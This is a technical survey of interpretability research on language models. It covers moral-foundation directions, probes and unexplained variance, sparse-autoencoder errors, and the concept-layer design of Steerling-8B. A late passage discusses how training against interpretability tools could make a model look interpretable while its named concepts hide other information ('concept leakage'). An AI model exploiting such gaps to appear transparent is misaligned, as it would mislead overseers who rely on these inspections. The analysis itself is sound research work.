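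$$v_i = \sqrt{c}\,u + \sqrt{1-c}\,e_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_i \cdot v_j = c$$

With $c = 0.26$, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six foundations, and the rest is specific to one.

The shared quarter doesn't seem to be a by-product of the method. Reblitz-Richardson used the same method to build six probes for unrelated properties, such as tense, sentiment and topic, and their average similarity was only 0.013. But the shared part could represent emotional intensity instead of morality, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. A control using sentences that are emotional but not moral is still needed to test this.

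The proportion also depends on the method. At the first layer, subtracting averages gave a similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for trained probes. Comparing the unrelated properties with the same neutral sentences raised their similarity to 0.53, because every direction then included the same step away from those sentences. But with 32 training pairs and 2,048 numbers per activation, each estimated direction also contains random error, which makes the foundations look more distinct than they are.

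Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, only 12% of the squared length of a dilemma probe's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Some of the rest probably reflects style, because the dilemmas, unlike the original sentences, read like short stories.

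### One direction, a few clusters or separate foundations?

These results fit a mixture better than any row of the table. In this mixture, all the foundations share one part, and other parts distinguish some foundations much better than others. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues tested. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart across all 14 models, which corresponds to AUCs of roughly 0.52 to 0.58. Loyalty and authority are also the most similar pair at the middle layer of OLMo-2 1B.

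That doesn't necessarily mean the models confuse loyalty with authority. Loyalty was also the hardest foundation to separate from the control posts, so the loyalty scenarios may have produced a direction that works poorly on Reddit posts.

Neither study found the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and also at the middle layer of OLMo-2 1B (0.29 against 0.26). But Reblitz-Richardson's formal test of the grouping had almost no power, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value could never fall below 0.10. The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten.

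*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* reports a hierarchical arrangement that does fit the theory. It used different models and compared the patterns of similarity between activations, so the disagreement could come from the models, the texts or the method. The two groups are not fixed even in people, since research that Yu and colleagues cite finds that the relations between foundations vary across cultures.

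### Moral concerns or subject matter?

A direction for authority might represent the moral concern, or it might represent bosses, governments and rules in general. The SAE features suggest that subject matter accounts for much of what is represented. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe the features they had selected for each foundation, and five people who knew the theory checked the descriptions. Some features fit well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, care has separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. But one feature selected for authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one selected for sanctity responds to text about health and drug metabolism. Yu and colleagues found no feature that they could confidently assign to loyalty.

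Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, split each foundation into a virtue and a vice, such as respecting authority and subverting it. For each of the ten resulting categories, they averaged the activations of its most typical actions, after subtracting the overall average. They then compared the two poles of each foundation in 23 models:

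| Foundation | Average cosine similarity of virtue and vice | Models with a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

For authority, virtue and vice point in a similar direction, presumably because obeying a teacher and defying one are both about teachers. They should point in opposite directions if the activations mainly represented right and wrong. The negative values for sanctity and loyalty are better evidence of a moral distinction, although respectful and disgusting acts also differ in their vocabulary.

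Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the activations of moral sentences without using the foundation labels. In OLMo-2 7B, the match between clusters and foundations was at most 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So although a supervised probe can find the foundations, they are not the main way moral sentences differ in this model's activations.

### From geometry to theory

Yu and colleagues argue that their results support pluralist theories, such as moral foundations theory, over the view that harm underlies all moral judgment. In an appendix they are more cautious, rightly noting that the geometry does not directly test moral foundations theory as an account of human thinking.

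One problem is that models learn from text by people who already use these categories. English has different words for betrayal, disobedience and filth, and people discuss them in different situations, so a model that predicts text well has to tell them apart. It also has to tell tennis from football, but that isn't evidence of separate mental systems for the two sports. The test materials also come from the theory, since psychologists wrote the original scenarios to fit the foundations and annotators used the foundations to label the posts.

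*MFTCXplain* (2025) describes earlier research in which models that used all of a person's words predicted their moral concerns better than methods that used only moral vocabulary. A direction for a moral foundation may therefore reflect the topics that people with that concern tend to discuss.

Separate directions are also what the harm theory would lead us to expect. Schein and Gray don't deny that people can tell betrayal from disobedience. They claim that both seem wrong because both seem harmful. If $S$ is the finding that a model separates the foundations, its effect on the odds between the theories is

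$$\frac{P(\text{pluralism} \mid S)}{P(\text{harm} \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid \text{pluralism})}{P(S \mid \text{harm})} \times \frac{P(\text{pluralism})}{P(\text{harm})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that separation is 95% likely if pluralism is true and 90% likely if the harm theory is true. Someone who gave each theory a 50% chance should then raise pluralism to about 51% after observing separation.

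A defender of the inference can reply that the text is evidence about people, because its writers were making moral judgments and language is one of the main ways people teach and enforce norms. The models also received no foundation labels in training, so the separation could have failed to appear. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that language models can provide some evidence about moral psychology, but they don't help us choose between theories that predict the same separation. The missing individualizing and binding groups are also weak evidence against moral foundations theory, because the way people write could hide a grouping that exists in how they judge.

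Evidence from people doesn't depend on text. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that brain activity for different harm violations converged in one region, the precuneus, and activity for different purity violations in another, the left inferior frontal gyrus. This is some evidence against a harm-only theory. But purity violations involving disease converged in a different set of regions from those involving sex, which is some evidence against treating sanctity as a single foundation. Differences in subject matter could also explain some of these results.

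### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could test whether geometry can distinguish the theories by training small models on two artificial collections of text that describe the same acts in the same words. In one, the writers would condemn acts only in proportion to the harm they perceive. In the other, they would also condemn disloyalty, disobedience and impurity when they perceive no harm. If the foundation directions looked the same in both models, researchers could not infer the theory from the geometry. If the directions differed, they could check which of the two models an ordinary language model resembles more. The result would still be about the people who wrote the ordinary model's training text. Only experiments on people can settle whether harm drives moral judgment, for instance by changing how harmful an act seems while keeping everything else about it the same.

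It would be easier to test which theory offers the best vocabulary for describing a model. No study seems to have compared rival moral schemes inside one model, and Yu and colleagues list the harm theory among the frameworks they leave for later. The comparison needs one set of texts with labels from all three theories. *MoVa* (2025) already supplies instructions with which a language model can label text for the seven cooperation domains, and people could rate the perceived harm. The most useful texts are those on which the schemes disagree:

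- A man refuses to take in his homeless brother. (Cooperation theory has a domain for family duty.)
- A soldier, alone at home, wipes his boots with his regiment's old banner. (This is disloyal, but it has no obvious victim.)
- A passer-by runs into a burning house to save a stranger. (Cooperation theory counts this as heroism, while moral foundations theory would have to file it under care.)

An encoding probe could then measure how much each scheme improves the prediction of a model's activations beyond the other two schemes and columns for subject, emotion and word identity. Because the schemes have different numbers of categories, each should also be compared with random labels that have the same number of categories.

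### No share of variance yet

None of the studies described here reports how much of the activation variance moral labels explain. Li and colleagues report the reverse, how much of the variance in *human ratings* the activations predict, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.26, or 0.34 for care and harm alone. Each rating came from a single annotator, so noise in the ratings probably lowers the figure. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, found that about 5% of the neurons that an interpretability tool listed for moral prompts had descriptions related to ethics. This is a share of neurons, not of variance, and it depends on how the tool words its descriptions.

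The Reddit results allow a rough calculation for a single direction. If half the posts are about authority and the two groups are $d = 0.39$ standard deviations apart, the label explains

$$\frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4} = \frac{0.038}{1.038} \approx 3.7\%$$

of the variance *along the authority direction*. The posts may also differ along other directions, so this doesn't fix the share for the whole activation. But even the largest separation in any base model, 0.71, gives only about 11% along the direction that Yu and colleagues built for that very foundation.

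## What the schemes leave unexplained

In the models that Houghton and colleagues studied, word class explains 1–3% of the variance of individual tokens, while 56–72% depends on the context. Clinical, legal and moral labels would probably explain even less on ordinary text. A scheme can leave variance unexplained even when it has the right concept, so the rest doesn't necessarily consist of concepts experts don't have.

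### Three causes of a poor fit

A concept may be *missing* from the scheme, such as a pattern of facts that matters to judges but has no CATO factor. It may be *badly coded*, with label values that are wrong or too coarse. For example, CATO's yes/no label for whether a secret could be reverse-engineered would be too coarse if the model represents how easy that would be. Or the label values may be right but the probe may have the *wrong functional form*, because the activation doesn't vary linearly with them or because two labels' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

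These causes can look alike. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review research that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced on such a circle. An encoding probe would then explain these shares of the variance between days:

| Labels | Share explained | Problem |
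|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | missing concept |
| Weekday or weekend | 32% | badly coded concept |
| A number from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday) | 33% | wrong functional form |
| A yes/no column for each day | 100% | none |

The second and third rows are almost equal, so researchers can't identify the cause from the share of variance alone. They can find it by changing one thing at a time and testing on new text. If the same labels explain more when the probe gets a column for every value or every combination of labels, the form was wrong. If finer or more careful labels explain more, the coding was bad. If neither helps, the scheme probably lacks a label needed to explain the remaining variance. Extra columns can also pick up accidental patterns, so each comparison needs a control with the same number of shuffled columns.

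### Sorting the remainder

Researchers use a similar procedure to sort the remainder into kinds. They add groups of predictors to the encoding probe one at a time and record how much each group raises the share explained on new text. If they add the expert labels first, they attribute to the labels everything that the labels and later groups both explain, which leaves the smallest remainder possible under that scheme.

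| What the remainder may contain | Test | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity and other token-level detail | Add the average activation of each token | missing concept |
| Position | Add the average activation at each position, and the distance from the last sentence or paragraph break | missing concept, or wrong form if position is a single number |
| A few very large dimensions | Remove the first principal component and repeat the analysis | none of the three, since these values mostly don't depend on meaning |
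| Interactions between categories | Add a column for each combination, and check that two halves of the data agree | wrong form |
| Context-specific content | Predict what is left from the preceding token's activation or the average over the passage | any of the three |
| Concepts with no expert label | Look for directions in what is left that recur in new text and affect the output | missing concept |

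The remainder is the part of an activation that a given short description of the text fails to predict. Almost none of it is random noise, because a model computes the same activation every time it processes the same text, apart from rounding differences. The context row is therefore partly a catch-all that includes topics and tones for which another scheme may well have a label.

### Details that categories are meant to ignore

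Expert categories are meant to generalise. Universal Dependencies, for example, tags both "dog" and "idea" as nouns so that linguists can describe what nouns have in common. But a model that predicts text has to distinguish the two words, because different words follow them.

When Houghton and colleagues removed the noun–verb direction, over 99% of the variance due to word identity remained. Word class and word identity lie in almost separate directions, so a scheme that labels only the class misses nearly everything specific to the word, and a better definition of "noun" would not recover it.

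Interactions are different, because the scheme has both labels but adding their effects gives the wrong result. In the starting activations, the interaction between a word and its class makes up less than 1% of the variance due to word, class and interaction together. By the last layer it makes up 5–24%, so the model builds most of it while processing the text. Between 7% and 24% of the interaction lies along the directions for word and class, several times what would be expected by chance. Erasing those directions therefore removes part of the interaction too, while subtracting the averages does not.

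The boundary between interaction and context depends on the layer. In Houghton and colleagues' test, the previous word's activation predicted little of the interaction at the last layer, but up to 44% of it a quarter of the way through the BabyLM models. So some of what looks like word-specific grammar in early layers is carried over from the previous word.

Some features may not have a fixed meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions. One pair separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

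To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one member of a pair and had a language model judge which member's examples the output resembled. For the casino pair, the judge was undecided 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 71% of the time when they came from other texts. The researchers acknowledge that the features may stand for something abstract that is hard to name. But if the features' meaning depends on the text, no list of fixed labels will describe them.

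### Position and very large dimensions

Annotation schemes are written for human readers, who can see where they are on a page. Few schemes label position, but a model needs this information, for instance to predict whether a sentence is about to end.

A simple way to measure position is to average over many texts. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) writes the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ roughly as

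$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{rest}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average for text $c$ minus $\mu$. With enough unrelated texts, the effects of the particular words at position $t$ largely cancel out, leaving what the position itself contributes. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) similarly splits each activation into a positional and a semantic part.

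However, a study that records position only as the number of tokens from the start of the text codes it badly. Sun and colleagues compared features with three distances across 5,000 texts and found that some track distance from the start of the text, some from the start of the paragraph and some from the start of the sentence. The paragraph and sentence features were most prominent before layer 10. The paragraph features did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted only for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks.

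Very large dimensions can change the apparent size of everything else, so they need a separate check. Houghton and colleagues repeated their analysis of Pythia 1.4B without rescaling the dimensions. Excluding context, the interaction's share of the variance barely changed (from 24.2% to 23.8%), but the share due to class rose from 8.6% to 12.4%.

The same dimensions can mislead anyone who searches the remainder for new concepts. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The SAEs had rebuilt the dominant direction from different, largely arbitrary sets of features. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, 73–99.5% of the top features in affected models had a match. Without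 this step, a researcher could work hard to name features that another training run would not reproduce.

### Predictions and progress

Most expert labels describe the text so far, but part of a language model's activation concerns predicting the next token.

Sun and colleagues found features near the end of Gemma 2 2B that raise or lower the chance of tokens with a particular first letter. For one feature, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Another pair of features closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing one of them changed that uncertainty much more than removing random features did. These features concern what may come next and how sure the model is, which an annotator labeling the text has no reason to record.

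Frequently active features seem to reflect something in the activations themselves. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of all these features and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned hardly any frequently active features. Removing the same number of rarer features had no comparable effect. Some frequently active features do fit expert schemes, though, since one group tracks parts of speech.

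Information about upcoming words can strongly affect a model's output while accounting for little of the variance in its activations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that assigned each token in the vocabulary a direction, based on how strongly changes in the activation affect the chance that the model produces that token now or later. The best 16 of these directions captured only about 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept's vector. But swapping this part of the vector for the matching part of another concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

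Models also represent how much they still have to write. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the remaining length of their answers. On natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 57–88% of a statistical baseline's. When a model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered its answer, the probe's predicted length rose by over 70 tokens on average, while the baseline's fell by 0.7. The probe may partly have learned that "Wait" usually comes before more text. Steering is better evidence that the direction matters. On maths problems, pushing Llama-3.1-8B along it made answers longer, and pushing the other way made them shorter.

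*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used probes to predict how far a model had got through its written reasoning. The probes worked reasonably well on reasoning of up to 16,000 tokens and less well on longer examples. Token position probably accounts for some of their accuracy, because text far from its start tends to be nearer its end. A scheme for labelling finished text could include an easily calculated "fraction completed" label, but linguists and clinicians have had no use for one.

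### Concepts as regions and curves

A scheme can contain the right label and still fail because the concept isn't a single direction. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions and describe each activation as

$$h \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions in which activations vary inside that region, and $z$ gives the distance along each. They fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

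Some regions are narrow. One contains uses of the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from committees and historic registers. Other regions cover a whole theme, such as film genres. Emotions occupy several neighbouring regions, including one for happiness and one for surprise.

In an extreme, invented example, half of all emotion words have activations around (0, 4), the other half around (0, −4), and everything else around (0, 0). Emotion words therefore also average (0, 0), so the label "emotion" explains none of the variance. A linear decoding probe can't separate emotion words from the rest either, although anyone who knew the three regions could do it almost perfectly. Separate labels for the two groups would solve the problem, so whether this counts as bad coding or the wrong form depends partly on whether the scheme offers finer labels.

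Variation inside the regions is harder to capture. The difference between sport and politics may follow one direction for "National" and another for a different word. A single "sport" label would then average over these directions, and the probe would need a column for each combination of label and region to separate them.

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the regions' centres and the directions inside them matter to the model by changing them and checking its answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the centres alone were enough to control facts such as which continent something belongs to. Without the directions, accuracy at controlling which option the model picks in multiple-choice questions fell from 80% to 39%. These results are better evidence of what matters to the model than the regions themselves, since the method would divide any data into regions. The comparison with SAEs is less clear because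 the two methods were judged by different criteria. People and a language model judged 96% of the regional description interpretable, against 29% for SAEs, but they compared an activation with its neighbours in the region, while they had to rely on published descriptions for the SAE features.

Graded labels have the same problem when a representation is curved. As in the weekday example, a numeric label can be correct for every token and still leave two-thirds of the variance unexplained. The circles may matter in some models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, swapping only the circular part between inputs had most of the effect of swapping the whole layer. GPT-2 also has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and nobody has tested whether it uses them.

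### What SAEs leave out

SAEs also leave a remainder, the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction, which researchers often call *dark matter*. It differs from what an expert scheme leaves unexplained. An SAE may reconstruct position well even though the scheme has no label for it, and it may miss a rare concept that people can easily name. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example of such a miss from Anthropic's research. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million features.

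Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided this error into two parts. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation:

$$h - \text{SAE}(h) = Bh + \text{nonlinear error}$$

If an SAE lacks a feature, the error contains that feature's direction times its strength. A linear probe can often read the strength from the activation, so $B$ can predict this part of the error. Errors the SAE itself introduces, for example by switching a feature off below a threshold, are not linear in the activation. Missing features are therefore more likely to appear in the linear part of the error.

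Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error, averaged over dimensions. A separate linear probe predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens. In the middle layers, a larger dictionary with the same number of active features reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same size. A better method of choosing the active features hardly reduced the nonlinear error either.

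Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. Both parts still affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Shi and colleagues add that linear predictability shows only that the error has structure, which need not consist of concepts a person could interpret.

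If missing features cause much of the error, an SAE trained on a narrower domain should have less error. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and compared them with general-purpose SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance. Their error was smaller, and less of it was linearly predictable. The paper's examples of medical SAE features include ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while its examples from a general-purpose SAE include ones for the words "often" and "get".

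The result suggests that a general SAE uses much of its limited dictionary for common patterns and misses specialist ones. A researcher who looks for clinical categories in such an SAE may wrongly conclude that the model lacks them. But most of the medical text came from a single set of exam questions, so the gain may be smaller on patients' notes or forum posts. The nonlinear error could still contain concepts that take the form of regions or curves, so O'Neill and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires.

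It is hard to state how much SAEs leave unexplained overall. Shi and colleagues compare four published figures, one from Engels and colleagues and three from reports by Templeton, Ameisen and Lindsey and their respective colleagues, and warn that they measure different things:

| Source | Model | Unexplained | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | at most 35% | activation variance |
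| Engels and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | $0.186 + 2.708 \times \text{width}^{-0.317}$ | activation variance |
| Ameisen and colleagues | an 18-layer model | 39% | influence along paths from input to output |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about three-quarters | prompts, by the researchers' own judgment of whether they had a satisfying explanation |

In the second row, "width" is the number of features in the SAE. The formula gives about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million, and levels off at 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation from SAEs of the sizes tested, so a different method might do better.

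The figure for how much of the 18-layer model is explained depends heavily on whether we count whole paths or single links. Ameisen and colleagues count a path as explained only if none of its steps passes through an unexplained part, which gives 61%. A second measure, which scores single links, gives 80%. The two figures are quite consistent, because the average path has 2.3 steps, and if each step had an independent 80% chance of being explained, about $0.8^{2.3} \approx 60\%$ of paths would be explained from end to end.

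## Going beyond expert terms: trained-in, discovered and free-text vocabularies

People have to learn an expert scheme before they can apply it, so most schemes have no more than a few hundred categories. To cover more of what a model represents, researchers have tried training the model on a much longer list of concepts, describing its activations in ordinary text, and finding ways to name and teach concepts that people don't yet have.

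### A list of 33,732 labels

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes the first approach. It describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters whose predictions pass through a layer of named concepts. The company found no existing list broad enough to label a whole training corpus, so it built one, called Atlas, mostly by machine:

1. A language model wrote short tags, usually 10 to 15, for each of 44 million passages. A passage about a Pokémon episode got "anime" and "fishing-techniques", among others.
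2. An algorithm sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. A language model rated how coherent the clusters were, and about 17,000 failed.
3. A language model named and described the remaining clusters, and the company merged near-duplicates.
4. A smaller classifier learned to assign the resulting labels to new text, then labelled the training corpus of over a trillion tokens.

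The final list has about 33,600 labels for content, such as "Infant feeding nutrition", and about 130 for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to AI alignment. The content labels reflect the corpus they came from, so 38% of the list falls under science and 8% under medicine.

Atlas is far broader than any expert scheme but less precise. Each label has a one-sentence description but no written rules for borderline cases. The merging step combines concepts with similar names and descriptions, so it may also remove distinctions that experts need. For example, CATO's two reverse-engineering factors would be obvious candidates for merging.

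The labels are also noisy. A language model rated their relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50. Steerling-8B learned from the concepts that the classifier assigned to new passages, and these averaged only 2.94.

Guide Labs also had people check some of the names. For each concept, annotators saw words that were unusually common in passages with that label. In the first round they suggested a name themselves, and in 17% of responses they rated the words as too incoherent to form a recognisable concept. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, annotators who didn't know where each name came from gave the Atlas names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of different concepts with similar labels. This is good evidence that most Atlas names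 make sense, though from a small sample. But the annotators compared the names with words in the text, not with anything inside Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't show that the model uses the concepts as named.

### Three terms that add up to a prediction

Steerling-8B adds its concept layer after the last transformer layer. Two small networks read the activation $h$ and estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each concept is present. One network covers the labelled concepts and the other covers about 101,000 *discovered* concepts, which have no labels in training. Every concept also has a learned direction, $K_i$ for a labelled concept and $U_j$ for a discovered one. The model multiplies each direction by its concept's strength and adds up the results:

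$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The leftover term $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. The output layer receives the sum of all three terms. It has a list of weights $W_y$ for each token $y$, so the token's score, or *logit*, splits into three parts:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

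The three parts always add up exactly to the logit, even if every concept direction is random, because the leftover term $\varepsilon$ is defined as the difference. To judge the concepts, we therefore need to measure how much of the prediction comes from $\varepsilon$.

The design resembles an encoding probe built into the model. The labelled part $\hat{k}$ corresponds to the probe's prediction, except that the model estimates the strengths itself. The discovered concepts are trained to reproduce the remainder, which is $h$ minus the part the correct labels would supply.

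The labels apply to whole passages, while the strengths apply to tokens. To connect them, training treats the strengths as probabilities and calculates the chance that a concept appears at least once:

$$P(\text{concept in passage}) = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Training then pushes this value towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. One token with a strength of 0.78 gives about the same value as 150 tokens with a strength of 0.01 each, since $1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78$. A correct label for a passage is therefore weak evidence about which words express the concept.

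### What the figure of 0.876 measures

Guide Labs measures how much of the prediction passes through concepts with a figure called *concept contribution*:

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

For the finished model, the average on held-out text is 0.876. It would be easy to conclude that named concepts account for 88% of what the model predicts, but the numerator combines the labelled concepts with the discovered ones. Three invented examples give almost the same figure:

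| Labelled | Discovered | Leftover | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 3.5 | −3.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

In the second row, the labelled concepts supply only an eighth of the logit. In the third row, the two kinds of concept cancel each other out, and the leftover term supplies the whole logit. The measure can't distinguish these cases because it adds up absolute values.

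None of Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics gives a separate figure for the labelled concepts. The announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution comes from the concept layer, but it doesn't separate labelled from discovered concepts. The labelled concepts' share should be easy to calculate, because Guide Labs' released code includes a notebook that splits each token's logit into labelled, discovered and leftover parts.

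In a smaller experiment, on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the company compressed the directions of the discovered concepts, and concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. The compression didn't alter the labelled directions, so the discovered concepts had probably accounted for at least a tenth of the total, and perhaps much more. The finished model also uses up to 128 discovered concepts per token but at most 32 labelled ones.

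Even a separate figure would not be comparable with the shares of variance in earlier sections, because concept contribution measures the size of effects on one token's logit. A direction's effect on the output may not match its share of the variance.

### The cost of removing the leftover term

Removing the leftover term would force every prediction to pass through concepts, which might seem better if the term carries only about an eighth of the total. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version without the term, whose scores on five benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary models of the same size.

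The later technical report compared two of the smaller models, one trained with the leftover term and one without. The model without it was worse at predicting text throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation from four options, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the other model. Since guessing would get 25%, it had lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Its concept contribution was a perfect 1, but only because its predictions had nothing else to pass through. Guide Labs kept the leftover term.

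Compression may partly explain the difference between the two results. The earlier post doesn't mention any, but in the later design all the discovered directions lie in a space of only 256 dimensions, while the activations in this experiment have 2,304. The limit on additive labels therefore applies here too, and however many discovered concepts there are, they can't explain more variance than the top 256 principal components. Without the leftover term, the labelled concepts have to supply everything outside the 256-dimensional space.

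According to the announcement, removing the leftover term from the *finished* model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is consistent with the training experiment. During training, the company had randomly switched off parts of the leftover term so that the model would rely on it less. The term may also matter more for learning good activations than for using them afterwards. Multiple-choice tests are also fairly insensitive, because a model can lose much of its ability to predict text and still pick the right option.

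### Concept leakage

A labelled concept can come to represent more than its name, a problem called *concept leakage*. This can happen because training rewards the model for predicting text, and any number that reaches the output layer can carry information that helps. In an example from the technical report, the strength of "sports" also carries information about gender. The formula would still give the concept's exact effect on every logit, but someone who read "sports" in the explanation would not know that the effect partly reflected gender.

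The main protection is to replace the estimated strengths with the correct labels during part of training. These labels contain no hidden information, so the output layer has to learn to use the concepts as labelled. The company did this all the time at first, then reduced the rate to half by the end of the main training run. In the smaller models, reducing the rate to zero left capability unchanged but made the directions fit their names much less closely. A language model rated the fit at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the rate stayed at half.

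A finished model has no correct labels to use, so the company reduced the rate to zero in a shorter second stage of training. The average fit stayed about the same (3.73 before, 3.77 after). This is reassuring, but the rating is based on the tokens that a direction makes more likely. The "sports" direction could promote all the right words while small changes in its strength still carried information about gender.

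A second safeguard penalises correlation between the labelled and discovered parts. In the main training run, this penalty changes only the discovered part, so it stops discovered concepts from duplicating labelled ones but does not remove extra information from the labelled part. It also detects only linear relationships.

Conditional probing would test for leakage more directly. One classifier would predict gender from the correct "sports" label, and another from that label and the model's "sports" strength. If the second predicted gender more accurately, the strength would contain information about gender that the label lacks. Some of the gain could be legitimate, for example if passages that are more about sport also mention men more often. The comparison should therefore control for how much of each passage is about sport.

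Concepts can also become hard to separate without any leakage, because their labels occur together. Schut (2025) tested this in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* by strengthening the association between redness and triangles in artificial images. As the association grew, the directions for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" appeared more important for recognising striped triangles. Many of the 33,732 Atlas labels must occur together at least as often as redness and triangles did.

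### Do the concepts explain the output?

simulus, in *simulus shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to training on concept labels at all. The post calls it an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the same tool that people use to inspect it. Such training could make a model look interpretable even though the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

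The design answers the literal version of this objection because the concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output. Removing a concept's term changes every logit by exactly the amount the formula gives, whereas an ordinary probe may find a direction that the model never uses.

But the formula covers only the last step. Most of the computation that determines what the model writes happens in the transformer before the concept layer, and the formula doesn't explain it. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and claims to explain only specified parts of the computation.

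In the report's main example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises spreading the risk. For the highlighted part of the answer, the leading concepts are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These accurately describe the answer's topic. But an answer recommending a single stock could well activate the same five concepts, so the list doesn't explain why the model gave the advice it did.

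Steering experiments also suggest that earlier layers don't necessarily use the concepts in the same form. After the main training run, the company added concept directions to the activations before the concept layer. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's strength stayed near zero however much of its direction the researchers added. They attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training, so they added short training phases in which it learned to respond to them. Average scores for expressing the target concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and scores for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. The improvement makes the concepts more useful for control, but it provides less evidence about how the model used them before this extra training.

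### What the discovered concepts look like

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines the concepts that the model learned without labels. The company names each concept by looking at the tokens that the concept's direction makes most likely. These concepts include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors and broken Unicode characters.

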